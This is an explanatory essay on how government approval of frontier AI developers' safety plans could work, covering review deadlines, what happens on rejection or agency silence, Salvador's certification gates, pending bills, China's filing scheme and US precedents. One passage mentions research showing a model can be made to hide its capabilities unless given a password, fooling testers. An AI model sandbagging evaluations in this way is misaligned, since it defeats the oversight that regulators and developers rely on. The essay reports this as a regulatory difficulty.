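# Government approval of AI developers' safety plans: review deadlines and what happens when a plan is rejected

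## How a plan-approval scheme works

A plan-approval scheme for artificial intelligence is a legal arrangement in which a company writes its own plan for keeping its AI models safe and a public authority decides whether the plan is good enough. The companies discussed here are frontier developers, the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer's plan takes effect, or the activity it covers may begin, only after the authority accepts it. The plan sets out the severe risks the developer's models may pose and what the developer will do about them. Severe risks are risks of very large harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) considers harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which might follow if a model helped someone make a biological weapon or if people lost control of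 it.

Some proposals also set a review deadline by which the authority must approve or reject the plan. A legislature that sets one also has to specify what happens to the developer if the authority rejects the plan, and what happens if the deadline passes before the authority decides.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates the current AI industry and comes from the study of corporate crime. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), John Braithwaite argued that detailed rules for a whole industry took years to write and gave company lawyers many loopholes, while companies that regulated themselves voluntarily commonly ignored advice that cost them real money. He proposed that the government compel each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax, and it could not approve any that fell below minimum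 standards in the statute. Citizens' groups could comment on the rules, and breaking an approved rule would be punishable by law. The company would also pay for its own inspectors, whose director would commit a crime by failing to tell the agency when management overruled them.

Parts of such a scheme already existed. American coal-mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the mine roof, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for not following the approved plan. It was the only case Braithwaite knew of in which an executive went to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had approved.

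Ten years later Braithwaite and the legal economist Ian Ayres reworked the proposal in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They described it as subcontracting, in which the state can give a firm the job of writing the rules, checking compliance or punishing breaches without having to give it the other jobs. They argued that public enforcement of the privately written rules would probably still be needed. They also noted that not every firm would have to write a plan. A regulator could write "backstop" rules for all firms and let any firm that disliked them propose its own, which would spare small firms the cost of drafting.

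In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify such schemes as management-based regulation, in which the government regulates how a firm plans. Governments can also regulate the equipment and methods a firm uses, or the harm it causes. Under management-based regulation, the firm must identify hazards, choose its own measures against them, train its staff, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. They argue that the firm knows its own risks better than an inspector does, that its managers are more likely to find their own rules reasonable and so follow them, and that they are free to find something cheaper or better than the official fix.

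Planning rules are not the best choice everywhere. Where the government can easily measure the harm, Coglianese and Lazer's analysis favours setting a limit and letting firms choose how to meet it. Where firms are similar and their technology changes little, the government can prescribe the technology. The case for planning rules is strongest where the harm is hard to measure and firms are too varied, or change too fast, for a common prescription. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, because a regulator cannot measure the harm by waiting for catastrophes and the technology changes from month to month. It fits less well on variety, since there are few firms and their methods have a lot in common.

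Experience with environmental regulation also gives some reason to keep expectations for plan approval modest. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can do some good, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

### From submission to appeal

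Suppose a fictional developer, Corvane, needs an approved safety plan before it can release a new model, and the law gives the authority 90 days to review it.

Some of the work may happen before the formal start. Braithwaite found that mining companies would talk informally with officials before filing a plan, to learn whether a new approach might be approved. By then most mine plans took only a couple of person-days of agency time, though an innovative one could take up to thirty. Corvane's plan would surely count as innovative, and thirty person-days may be too low an estimate.

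Corvane submits its plan on 2 March. The authority first checks whether the submission contains everything the law requires, without assessing its quality. On 16 March it tells Corvane that the section on cyberattacks contains no test results. Corvane sends them on 30 March, and the authority declares the submission complete. The 90-day review period starts that day, so the deadline is 28 June. The completeness check spares the authority from having to judge an incomplete plan under a deadline. It also gives the authority some control over when the review period starts, so the check needs its own time limit.

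On 9 May, day 40, the reviewers ask for the raw data behind an experiment that the plan covers in two lines. The request stops the clock. Corvane takes 25 days to answer, which moves the deadline to 23 July, 143 days after submission, although the statute sets a 90-day review. Stopping the clock prevents a developer from using up the review period by answering slowly, but if there is no limit on stops, an authority that is not ready to decide can keep delaying by asking more questions. A legislature might allow only one stop, or cap the total time the clock can be stopped.

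Outsiders may also want a say. Braithwaite favoured public comment but admitted that it takes time. He cites figures from 1973, when the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant if only the applicant took part, and 29 months if an outside party had full standing. A legislature that wants both public comment and a 90-day deadline has to limit the comment period to a few weeks.

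The authority must decide by 23 July whether to approve the plan, approve it on conditions or reject it. It gives reasons that refer to the criteria in the law. Corvane needs these reasons to know what to fix, and a court needs them to review the decision. Braithwaite's suggestions for coal mines show how much the criteria can differ. The legislature could forbid the agency to approve any rules that guarantee no more safety than the existing statute, or it could tell the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

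Suppose the authority rejects the plan because Corvane has not shown that its safeguards against misuse work. Corvane can resubmit, but if that restarts the full 90 days and the authority may object to parts it let pass the first time, the rounds could go on for a long while. Braithwaite expected lengthy redrafting and negotiation with reluctant firms. He was fairly optimistic about this period because a firm that followed its improved but still inadequate rules might already be protecting people better than before. That reasoning applies only if the firm may keep operating in the meantime.

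Corvane can also appeal. Depending on the statute, either a court reviews only whether the authority followed the law and gave adequate reasons, or a tribunal judges the plan afresh. Whether the rejection stays in force during the appeal matters at least as much, because if the appeal suspends it, Corvane can release the model before the appeal is decided.

A developer must follow the details of its approved plan. Chrysler departed from specifications in the application on which the US government had certified its vehicles' emissions. The company argued that the vehicles still met the federal limits, but as Braithwaite recounts, the appeals court upheld the penalties.

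### What happens on rejection, and what happens on silence

The default on rejection is the rule that governs Corvane after the authority rejects its plan. The default on silence is the rule that applies if the deadline passes without a decision. A statute can combine the two in almost any way.

| Event | Default | Where it leaves Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Ban | No release until the authority approves a new plan |
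| Rejection | Government-written rule | Release allowed, under measures the authority drafted |
| Rejection | Last approved plan | Business continues under the old plan |
| Rejection | Restrictions that tighten in steps | Business continues within limits, which narrow if Corvane fails to improve its plan |
| Silence | Deemed approval | Release allowed, under Corvane's own plan |
| Silence | Deemed refusal | The default on rejection applies, and Corvane can appeal |
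| Silence | Extension | Corvane waits for a new date |
| Silence | Court order to decide | Corvane waits, and sues for a decision |

When a plan is rejected, the government can write the rule itself. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, the federal government writes an air-pollution plan for a state whose own plan it rejects. This resembles the backstop of Ayres and Braithwaite, who noted that a sufficiently unpleasant backstop would push every firm to write its own rules. Legal theorists study this effect under the name "penalty defaults". For Corvane, the practical difficulty is that someone at the authority must be able to write the substitute.

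Falling back on the last approved plan is lenient and needs no new drafting. But the law needs another default for companies that have never had a plan approved. The last approved plan may also be out of date. If Corvane wrote it for a model that could barely program, it may contain nothing useful about a model that can break into networks.

The argument for restrictions that tighten in steps comes from work on penalties. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, explains that a regulator whose only formal power is drastic, such as revoking a licence, can credibly use it only against the worst offenders, and everyone else knows this. His example of a better design is Irish consumer law, which escalates from compliance notices through written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments to criminal prosecution. Scott is writing about firms that break rules rather than firms whose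 plans are rejected, but the same difficulty seems to apply, because an authority that can only ban a model may hesitate to reject a plan. Under a stepped default, Corvane might first have to limit its new model to existing customers, then switch off its riskier functions, and only after that withdraw it.

If the authority misses its deadline, the scheme's default determines who is hurt. Suppose the authority is short of staff and has not finished its review by the end of 23 July. Under deemed approval, Corvane may release the model the next morning, even though perhaps nobody has read the whole plan. Under deemed refusal, it may not, even though nobody has found a fault in the plan. Shortening the review period from 90 days to 45 would let more plans through without a full review under deemed approval, and block more of them without one under deemed refusal. Readers therefore can't judge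 how strict a proposal for "a 90-day review" is unless it states the default.

If the authority can extend the deadline, Corvane's position depends on how many times it may do so. If there is no limit, the deadline is only a target. If the remedy is a court order, Corvane has to wait for a judge, who will usually order the authority to make a decision but leave the outcome up to it.

Under deemed refusal, a plan counts as rejected if the office misses its deadline. How harsh this is depends on the default on rejection. If the default is a ban, an overworked office can halt a company by doing nothing. If the default is the last approved plan, Corvane carries on as before without its new model, and it may be able to keep that too if the old plan covers it.

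Review offices can fall years behind. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government audit in which officials in the two largest US meat-inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the food-safety plans in their districts. US meat plants do not need prior approval, so they kept operating under plans that no official had evaluated. Deemed approval would have had much the same result, whereas deemed refusal, combined with a ban on operating without approval, would have closed those plants.

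### One plan for the company or one for each model

Corvane's plan could cover the whole company, setting out how Corvane tests any model it trains, which results call for extra safeguards and who may stop a release. Developers call such documents safety frameworks, and Buhl and colleagues counted sixteen companies that by 2024 had promised to publish one. Once the plan was approved, Corvane could release successive models under it. The authority would have judged the method and would rely on the company to apply it properly.

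Approval of each model requires a narrower document, and the natural choice is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from capability tests and reports from outside experts who attacked the system, and the scope specifies who will have access and with what safeguards. Readers are supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

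Industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that following design rules had not made companies think about safety as a whole. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, though there is little hard evidence for this, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Some engineers think safety cases create false confidence because good ones are so hard to write or review.

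A scheme could use both documents. Corvane might argue in its safety case that the new model stays below the danger thresholds in its company-wide plan. The safety case would also have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe.

Under either approach, the statute has to specify what happens to models that customers are already using. If the authority rejects Corvane's revised company-wide plan, its older models might no longer be covered either. A ban "until a plan is approved" could stop only new releases, or it could force the company to switch off products that hospitals and banks depend on.

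When the authority approves each model separately, rejecting a new one does not, in principle, affect the older ones. But a model in use changes after approval. Corvane trains it further and connects it to new tools, and users find ways to get more out of it. The illustration by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a margin in the approval's scope for further training and a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and requires a new safety case once the model exceeds that margin. It is harder to handle a case where reviewers of the new model's plan discover that one of Corvane's standard tests is worthless. Every earlier approval that relied on the test is then in doubt, but those approvals stand unless the law lets the authority reopen them.

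### Licensing, disclosure and voluntary testing

A licence also requires permission in advance, but under licensing by fixed rules, the government writes the requirements and the applicant shows that it meets them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles under close oversight and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. It assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. Plan approval depends on the same assumption, and the paper accepts that anyone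 who disputes it may have reason to prefer more rules.

Under a disclosure law, a company must publish its plan or file it with the government, and may face penalties for lying or breaking its commitments, but it does not need approval. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can approve plans in advance, keep them on file without approving them, or look at them only during an inspection or after an accident. At the time of their study, Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States did not. According to Braithwaite, American oil companies had an engineer certify their spill plans, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plans only if oil was spilled.

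The number of plans to review partly explains this. More than 25,000 facilities came under the US workplace rule on hazardous chemicals, far too many for regulators to review their plans in advance, whereas there are only a few frontier AI developers. Coglianese and Lazer also see a stronger case for early review when nobody can specify in advance what a good plan contains, and when firms have an incentive to hide the results of their own analysis. Both conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI. But without criteria for a good plan, the authority would also find it harder to justify rejecting one.

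In voluntary testing, the least demanding arrangement for a developer, the developer lets a government body examine a model, usually before release. The testers may learn a great deal, but Corvane could decline, submit one model and withhold another, or release the model whatever they found. It doesn't legally need an answer from them, so a late or unfavourable one would not change what it may do.

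## The case for banning release until a plan is approved

Some proposals would forbid developers to release a model, or even to train one, until a public authority approves it. The ban stays in force if the authority rejects the application or never answers. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) calls this approval regulation and works out a detailed version for frontier AI, in which developers must demonstrate safety through experiments. The United States already regulates new drugs and new types of aircraft this way.

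### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters of a ban worry about harms that nobody can undo. In 1937 an American drug company, S.E. Massengill, shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve what was left. As Salvador recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

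One argument for requiring approval before release is that a released model may be impossible to recall. A trained AI model is essentially a computer file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it may have cost to train. If the developer publishes the weights or a foreign government steals them, no order can recall them. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, though that would not remove a weapon that somebody had already used the model to design.

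A ban also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the training records, the test results and the staff who understand them. Under a ban, gaps in the developer's evidence count against it, whereas a developer would gain by withholding information if the authority had to prove danger before it could act. Salvador cites as a warning Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. The company gave regulators technical-sounding excuses until 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators the truth. But Volkswagen needed government certification to sell those cars in the United States, so the burden of proof alone does not stop a firm from faking its evidence.

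Third, supporters of a ban on AI releases want the protection that Congress added to drug law in 1962, so that a dangerous model cannot be released just because an overworked reviewer didn't finish in time. Under the 1938 drug law, a company's application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected, normally within 60 days. When Frances Kelsey reviewed the application for thalidomide in the early 1960s, she kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the file incomplete, which restarted the deadline while doctors abroad traced severe birth defects to the drug. The 1962 law required the FDA's positive approval and, as Salvador notes, gave the agency 180 days.

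Whether the wait is worth it depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a release has a probability p of causing a loss L, review has a probability q of catching the problem, and each of t days of waiting costs c. Waiting pays if

p × q × L > c × t.

With invented figures of $500 billion for L, one half for q and $50 million a day for c, a 90-day wait is worthwhile if p is above 1.8%, and a year-long wait if p is above 7.3%. Supporters of a ban could reply that money is a poor measure of mass death or of losing control of AI, while sceptics could reply that q is close to zero, so almost no wait is worthwhile. On either view, the cost of a ban has no upper limit unless the review has a deadline.

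### Salvador's gates

Salvador bases most of his design on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration as the regulator. A model passes through five phases, and its developer needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next.

While planning its model, the fictional developer Corvane consults the regulator informally and then reports how much computation it intends to use. Normally, only models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) have to continue through the approval process. No model had exceeded that threshold when Salvador wrote. The regulator can also require a smaller model with an unusual design to continue.

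Before training, Corvane files a Training Authorization Application. It describes the model, its planned uses, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also forecasts how capable the model will be at set checkpoints during training. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials reviews the application and can demand any relevant information. If the board cannot verify that the forecasts are reasonable, it will probably refuse the application, and Corvane will not be allowed to start training. Corvane has reason to forecast accurately, because it would pay for unnecessary security if its forecast were too high, and its training run could be stopped if the forecast were too low.

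During training, Corvane tests the model at each checkpoint. If the results fall outside the forecast range, Corvane must revise its forecasts and may tighten security. In extreme cases, the board can pause the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems only a third of the way through training.

Meanwhile, to prepare for the release decision, the regulator leads work on a Certification Basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet. Corvane leads work on a certification plan, which sets out the experiments that will show the model meets them. Corvane therefore has less freedom than companies would have had under Braithwaite's proposal, where they also drafted the rules. The next phase begins once the regulator has verified both documents and has the final model.

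Corvane then runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without telling Corvane which ones. If the board cannot confirm that the model meets a requirement, it may ask for more evidence or conclude that the model fails as it stands. If it concludes that the model fails, Corvane can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release that the requirement does not cover. A refusal at this stage is therefore effectively a demand for revision, and the model stays off the market in the meantime. If the board is satisfied, it issues a deployment card that lists the conditions of release, and any other deployment is illegal.

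Certificates do not need regular renewal. After release, Corvane has to keep testing the model, report incidents and admit inspectors. The regulator can fine Corvane, suspend its certificate or revoke it.

The deadlines in this scheme apply only to the developer. If Corvane misses a date in its agreed training schedule, its certification may be late. But Salvador sets no deadline for the regulator to decide at any of the gates, and no consequence if it is slow. He reports that the FDA takes up to 30 days to review a plan for a clinical trial and six to ten months to review a new drug. His scheme could borrow such limits, but as written, the developer must wait however long the regulator takes.

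Salvador concedes five difficulties that he calls "deep", meaning that the scheme needs significant further work on them to succeed. A developer could win approval for one model and release another, or secretly start using a copy inside the company the day training ends. Researchers have shown that a model can be made to act less capable than it is unless the user supplies a password, which could fool the testers. Salvador looks partly to protected whistleblowers to help with such problems. The computation threshold goes out of date quickly. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its weights, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Slow approvals might also cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

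The other two deep difficulties weaken the case for a ban more. Nobody has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or experiments that reliably show a model meets them. The FAA can require ten minutes of emergency lighting after a crash landing because engineers understand how people escape from aircraft. Salvador does not attempt a complete list of requirements for AI. Without one, the board would have to rely heavily on its own judgement, and a developer could not know in advance what would satisfy it.

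### Other proposals for approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that approval regulation, applied simplistically, would fit frontier AI badly. The "product" is hard to define, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying it. It may be impossible to assign probabilities to the harms, which may also spread beyond the model's users. Salvador also cites them on the danger that developers will report false results. They do not rule out approval, and suggest that better tests and experience with other AI rules could help overcome some of these problems. Their paper leaves the deadline and the two defaults to whoever drafts a law.

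The campaign group ControlAI would go further than Salvador. Its policy proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would have national regulators issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold, and would have to submit a plan for reducing risks that included ways to shut the system down. Large data centres would need a second, and firms that build applications on a licensed model would need a third. The proposal would also prohibit some systems, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI, whatever safety plan the developer submitted. Regulators could delete a system that broke the prohibitions and pursue its developer under criminal law.

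The closest American bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what the department asks for, which may include code, training data and weights. A developer that does not comply cannot release its model, and each day of violation costs at least $1 million. The bill contains no safety criteria, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as prohibiting release until a model meets them.

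The department would give the developer a report on the results, but it could not fail the model. A developer that cooperated fully could release the model the day after receiving an alarming report. In its *Review* (2025) of the bill, the blog Chemical Facility Security News concluded that the department would have no regulatory oversight, but that the demands for information and the fine made the bill a de facto regulatory scheme. The department could hold up a release by asking for more material, since the bill puts no limit on its requests. If the department was slow to test, the developer would have to guess whether it had "participated" enough to release the model.

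The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day of its introduction, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial tracker, showed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Its ideas may survive in other bills. A wider draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office has two sections with the same headings as the core of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.

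A blog post, *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, describes how a ban could work with a fixed calendar. On 1 January each year, the regulator raises the permitted size of training runs. Developers that submit their models by 30 June get a decision on 31 December. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase. Models two or three generations behind the largest need no approval, so a refused model would eventually become legal.

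| Proposal | Review deadline | Default on rejection | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador | None; the two sides negotiate a timetable | No training or no release until the developer satisfies the board | The developer waits |
| ControlAI | None | No licence, so the developer may not proceed | Not stated; approval is automatic only for applications that add no significant capability |
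| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | None | Not applicable, since the department cannot reject a model | Not stated |
| *Rolling Thresholds* | 31 December for models submitted by 30 June | The developer waits until models of that size need no approval | Not stated, although the regulator must keep to its schedule |

### China's filing scheme

China already requires many companies to pass a government check before they offer generative AI to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, apply this requirement to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers most public chatbots. The company carries out a security assessment and files it with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which passes it to the national office.

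China's Interim Measures set no deadline for checking a generative AI service, and some applicants have waited months. The country's separate rules on registering algorithms give officials 30 working days to register a complete file, or to refuse an incomplete one and explain why. The administration had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and it has added more since. It publishes the names of the services it registers but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate or tell a refusal from an abandoned application.

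The Chinese scheme shows that officials can check hundreds of AI services before release without halting the industry. It is weaker evidence that they can judge catastrophic risk, because much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot will say. Companies test their systems for discrimination and violent content, but also for content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". Critics of approval regulation fear that governments will use it to restrict political content in this way.

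### Incumbents and political pressure

Established developers can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over large revenues. Salvador considers the burden on small and new firms a shallow problem, and a high computation threshold does exempt most of them. But while a newcomer that crosses the threshold waits for approval, its rivals are selling models that the authority approved earlier, and they profit from every month of delay. A ban without a deadline makes this worse. The calendar in *Rolling Thresholds* would help, because every developer that submits by 30 June gets its answer on the same day.

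A related worry is that if developers write the plans, established companies would have the most influence over what counts as a normal plan. Hawley seems to share this worry. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that in September 2026 he rejected proposals to let AI companies help write the regulations and called for making them liable for the harm their products cause.

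The other fear is that a government would use its veto to punish companies it dislikes. The US government began intervening in releases in 2026 without an approval statute. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June. OpenAI then planned to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, with the government approving customers one at a time (SAN, *The US has classified code as weapons before*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies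 has few clear limits.

Supporters of approval can cite the same events in arguing for a statute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, favours prior approval for the largest models if the procedures are formal and hard to abuse, but expects the government to improvise. He cites a point from Neil Chilson, a critic of the White House's intervention, that informal decisions favour companies with connections. A statute requiring published criteria and written reasons would give a company something to challenge in court.

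But under a strict ban, a hostile official could block a release by leaving the application undecided, without having to invent reasons for a rejection. To prevent misuse, *Rolling Thresholds* forbids the regulator from assessing a model's politics and requires it to keep to the schedule. One commenter still expected such a regulator to impose an unlimited pause as models approached superintelligence, because it could always find some danger in them.

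### *Freedman v. Maryland* and prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone may speak or publish. The leading case on how such permission must work began when Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have licensed the film.

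In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a film exhibitor's conviction because the state's censorship procedure gave exhibitors too little protection. If the censorship board banned a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and could not show the film until the case ended. The Court held that the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, and the court must decide promptly.

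If these requirements applied to AI, they would undo much of the case for a ban. The government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas Salvador wants the developer to prove it safe. An authority that missed its deadline would lose its power to block the model's release unless it had gone to court. As drafted, Salvador's gates and ControlAI's licences, neither of which has a deadline, would probably not meet these requirements.

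It is uncertain whether the requirements apply. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* makes the broadest argument that they should, reasoning that a language model produces words, words are speech, and so the Constitution forbids almost all regulation of AI. A reader replied that at most the output is speech, and that rules on matters such as safety testing govern conduct. The reply seems right about testing, but an order that blocks a model's release also blocks whatever the model would have written for the public.

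The nearest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student who wanted to publish an encryption program online in the 1990s. US export rules required a licence first. A federal judge ruled that code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel relied on *Freedman* to hold the restrictions unconstitutional. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer the application to the President, but the President had no deadline, and applicants could not get a court to review the final decision. SAN recounts that the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing finished. The opinion is therefore not binding, but it shows how a court might treat an open-ended review of software.

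The risk of a First Amendment challenge may depend largely on what the authority examines. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s procedures did not apply to permits for large events in city parks, because officials did not judge what the organisers wanted to say. Checking whether a model can break into computer networks is more like reviewing a park permit, while checking for misinformation is more like film censorship. Salvador's requirements would cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic harm, so his scheme is more exposed to a challenge than one confined to severe risks. Even a narrow review carries some risk, because testers often judge what a model can do by reading what it writes. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building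 free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

Congress could give the authority a short deadline and send disputed cases to a judge. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. Mehr News Agency's *Anthropic's Attempt to Intervene in AI Legislation*, a Persian-language article that relays Reuters and Politico, describes a bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a dangerous model but could not suspend one itself. Under that bill, a developer could release its model without waiting for approval, and the government would have to persuade the judge that the danger was real.

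## The case for a government-written rule when a plan is rejected

If the authority rejects a developer's plan, the developer may still release its model, but it must follow a rule written by the authority until it submits an acceptable plan. This would avoid the indefinite wait that a ban on release allows, while still giving the public some protection.

Under this arrangement, an authority that rejects a plan must write measures that it considers adequate and that the company can carry out. The main doubt about the idea is whether any authority could do this for frontier AI.

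The United States has used this arrangement against air pollution for more than fifty years, with mixed results.

### Deadlines and sanctions in the Clean Air Act

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants, and each state chooses its own mix of measures to meet them. Under section 110 of the Clean Air Act, each state has three years after EPA issues or revises a limit to hold public hearings, adopt a plan and submit it, though EPA can shorten that period.

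EPA has 60 days from receiving the plan to check that it is complete. The check may cover only the information that EPA needs to judge the plan. If EPA finds the plan incomplete, the law treats the state as having submitted nothing. If EPA has not found it incomplete after six months, the plan automatically counts as complete. EPA then has 12 months to decide, so the law gives it at most 18 months to review a complete plan. Corvane had no such protection in the earlier example because the authority controlled when the review period started.

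EPA must approve a plan that meets all the Act's requirements, even if it would have preferred other measures. It may also approve part of a plan and disapprove the rest. It may approve a revision based on a state's promise to adopt specific measures within a year, but the approval becomes a disapproval if the state breaks that promise. If an approved plan later proves inadequate, EPA can require the state to revise it by a deadline of at most 18 months, and it can correct an approval that it gave in error. These powers would help if reviewers approved several plans that rely on one of Corvane's standard tests and then discovered that the test is worthless.

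When EPA disapproves a state's plan, it must also issue a federal plan within two years, unless the state corrects the fault and EPA approves the correction first. EPA has the same duty if the state submits an incomplete plan or none. The federal plan regulates the state's power plants and factories directly.

Meanwhile, the state may face two sanctions under section 179, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The first applies if the state has not fixed the fault within 18 months, and the second six months after that. If EPA finds a lack of good faith, both apply at 18 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Federalism and the Clean Air Act* (2025) explains that EPA's regulations start with the sanction on new industry. In an area that exceeds a pollution limit, anyone who builds or expands a large source of pollution must arrange cuts elsewhere, normally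 between 1 and 1.5 tons for each new ton. The sanction raises this to 2 tons. The second sanction blocks most federal highway money for the area, though not money for safety projects or public transport. The threat of sanctions alone often makes a state comply.

Section 179 does not cover every plan. It applies to plans for areas that exceed a limit and to revisions that EPA has demanded.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date for a limit issued on 1 January 2030 | If the time runs out |
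|---|---|---|---|
| State submits a plan | 3 years | 1 January 2033 | EPA can find that the state failed to submit, and must then write a federal plan |
| EPA checks completeness | 60 days, with a final cut-off at 6 months | 1 July 2033 | The plan counts as complete |
| EPA approves or disapproves | 12 months | 1 July 2034 | The plan stays unapproved |
| State corrects a disapproved plan | 18 months, then 6 more | 1 January 2036, then 1 July 2036 | One sanction applies, then both, if section 179 covers the plan |
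| EPA issues a federal plan | 2 years from disapproval | 1 July 2036 | The state's old plan continues |

Even if everyone meets every deadline, the federal plan can arrive six and a half years after the limit. AI developers replace their models many times in that time.

The Act does not deem a plan approved if EPA misses its 12-month deadline. The state can enforce its new plan under state law, but the federal government cannot, as EPA's *About Air Quality Implementation Plans* notes. After 12 months without a decision on a revision, the only relief is that a governor may suspend part of the old plan for up to four months to stop a plant from closing for a year or more and putting many people out of work. EPA can overrule the suspension.

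EPA's silence also delays the federal plan. The two-year period starts only when EPA disapproves a plan or finds it missing or incomplete, so EPA has no duty to write a substitute while it leaves a complete plan undecided. A legislature that copied the Act for AI would settle what happens when a plan is rejected, but it would still need a default for when the regulator doesn't decide.

### How well EPA has kept its deadlines

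EPA often decides late. *EPA Has Reduced Its Backlog of State Implementation Plans* (2021), a report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found that 903 submissions were awaiting a decision on 1 January 2021 and that about 39% of them had passed the 12-month deadline. EPA had already reduced the backlog by then, partly by encouraging states to withdraw some submissions. States were often late too, submitting 51% of the required elements at least six months after they were due between 2013 and 2020.

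Staff shortages in some regional offices and the complexity of some plans explain part of the delay. But about 46% of the overdue elements were waiting on litigation or on legal questions that could set a national precedent, and more reviewers would not necessarily have resolved those sooner. An AI authority would probably face many such questions in its first years, because nearly every decision would set a precedent.

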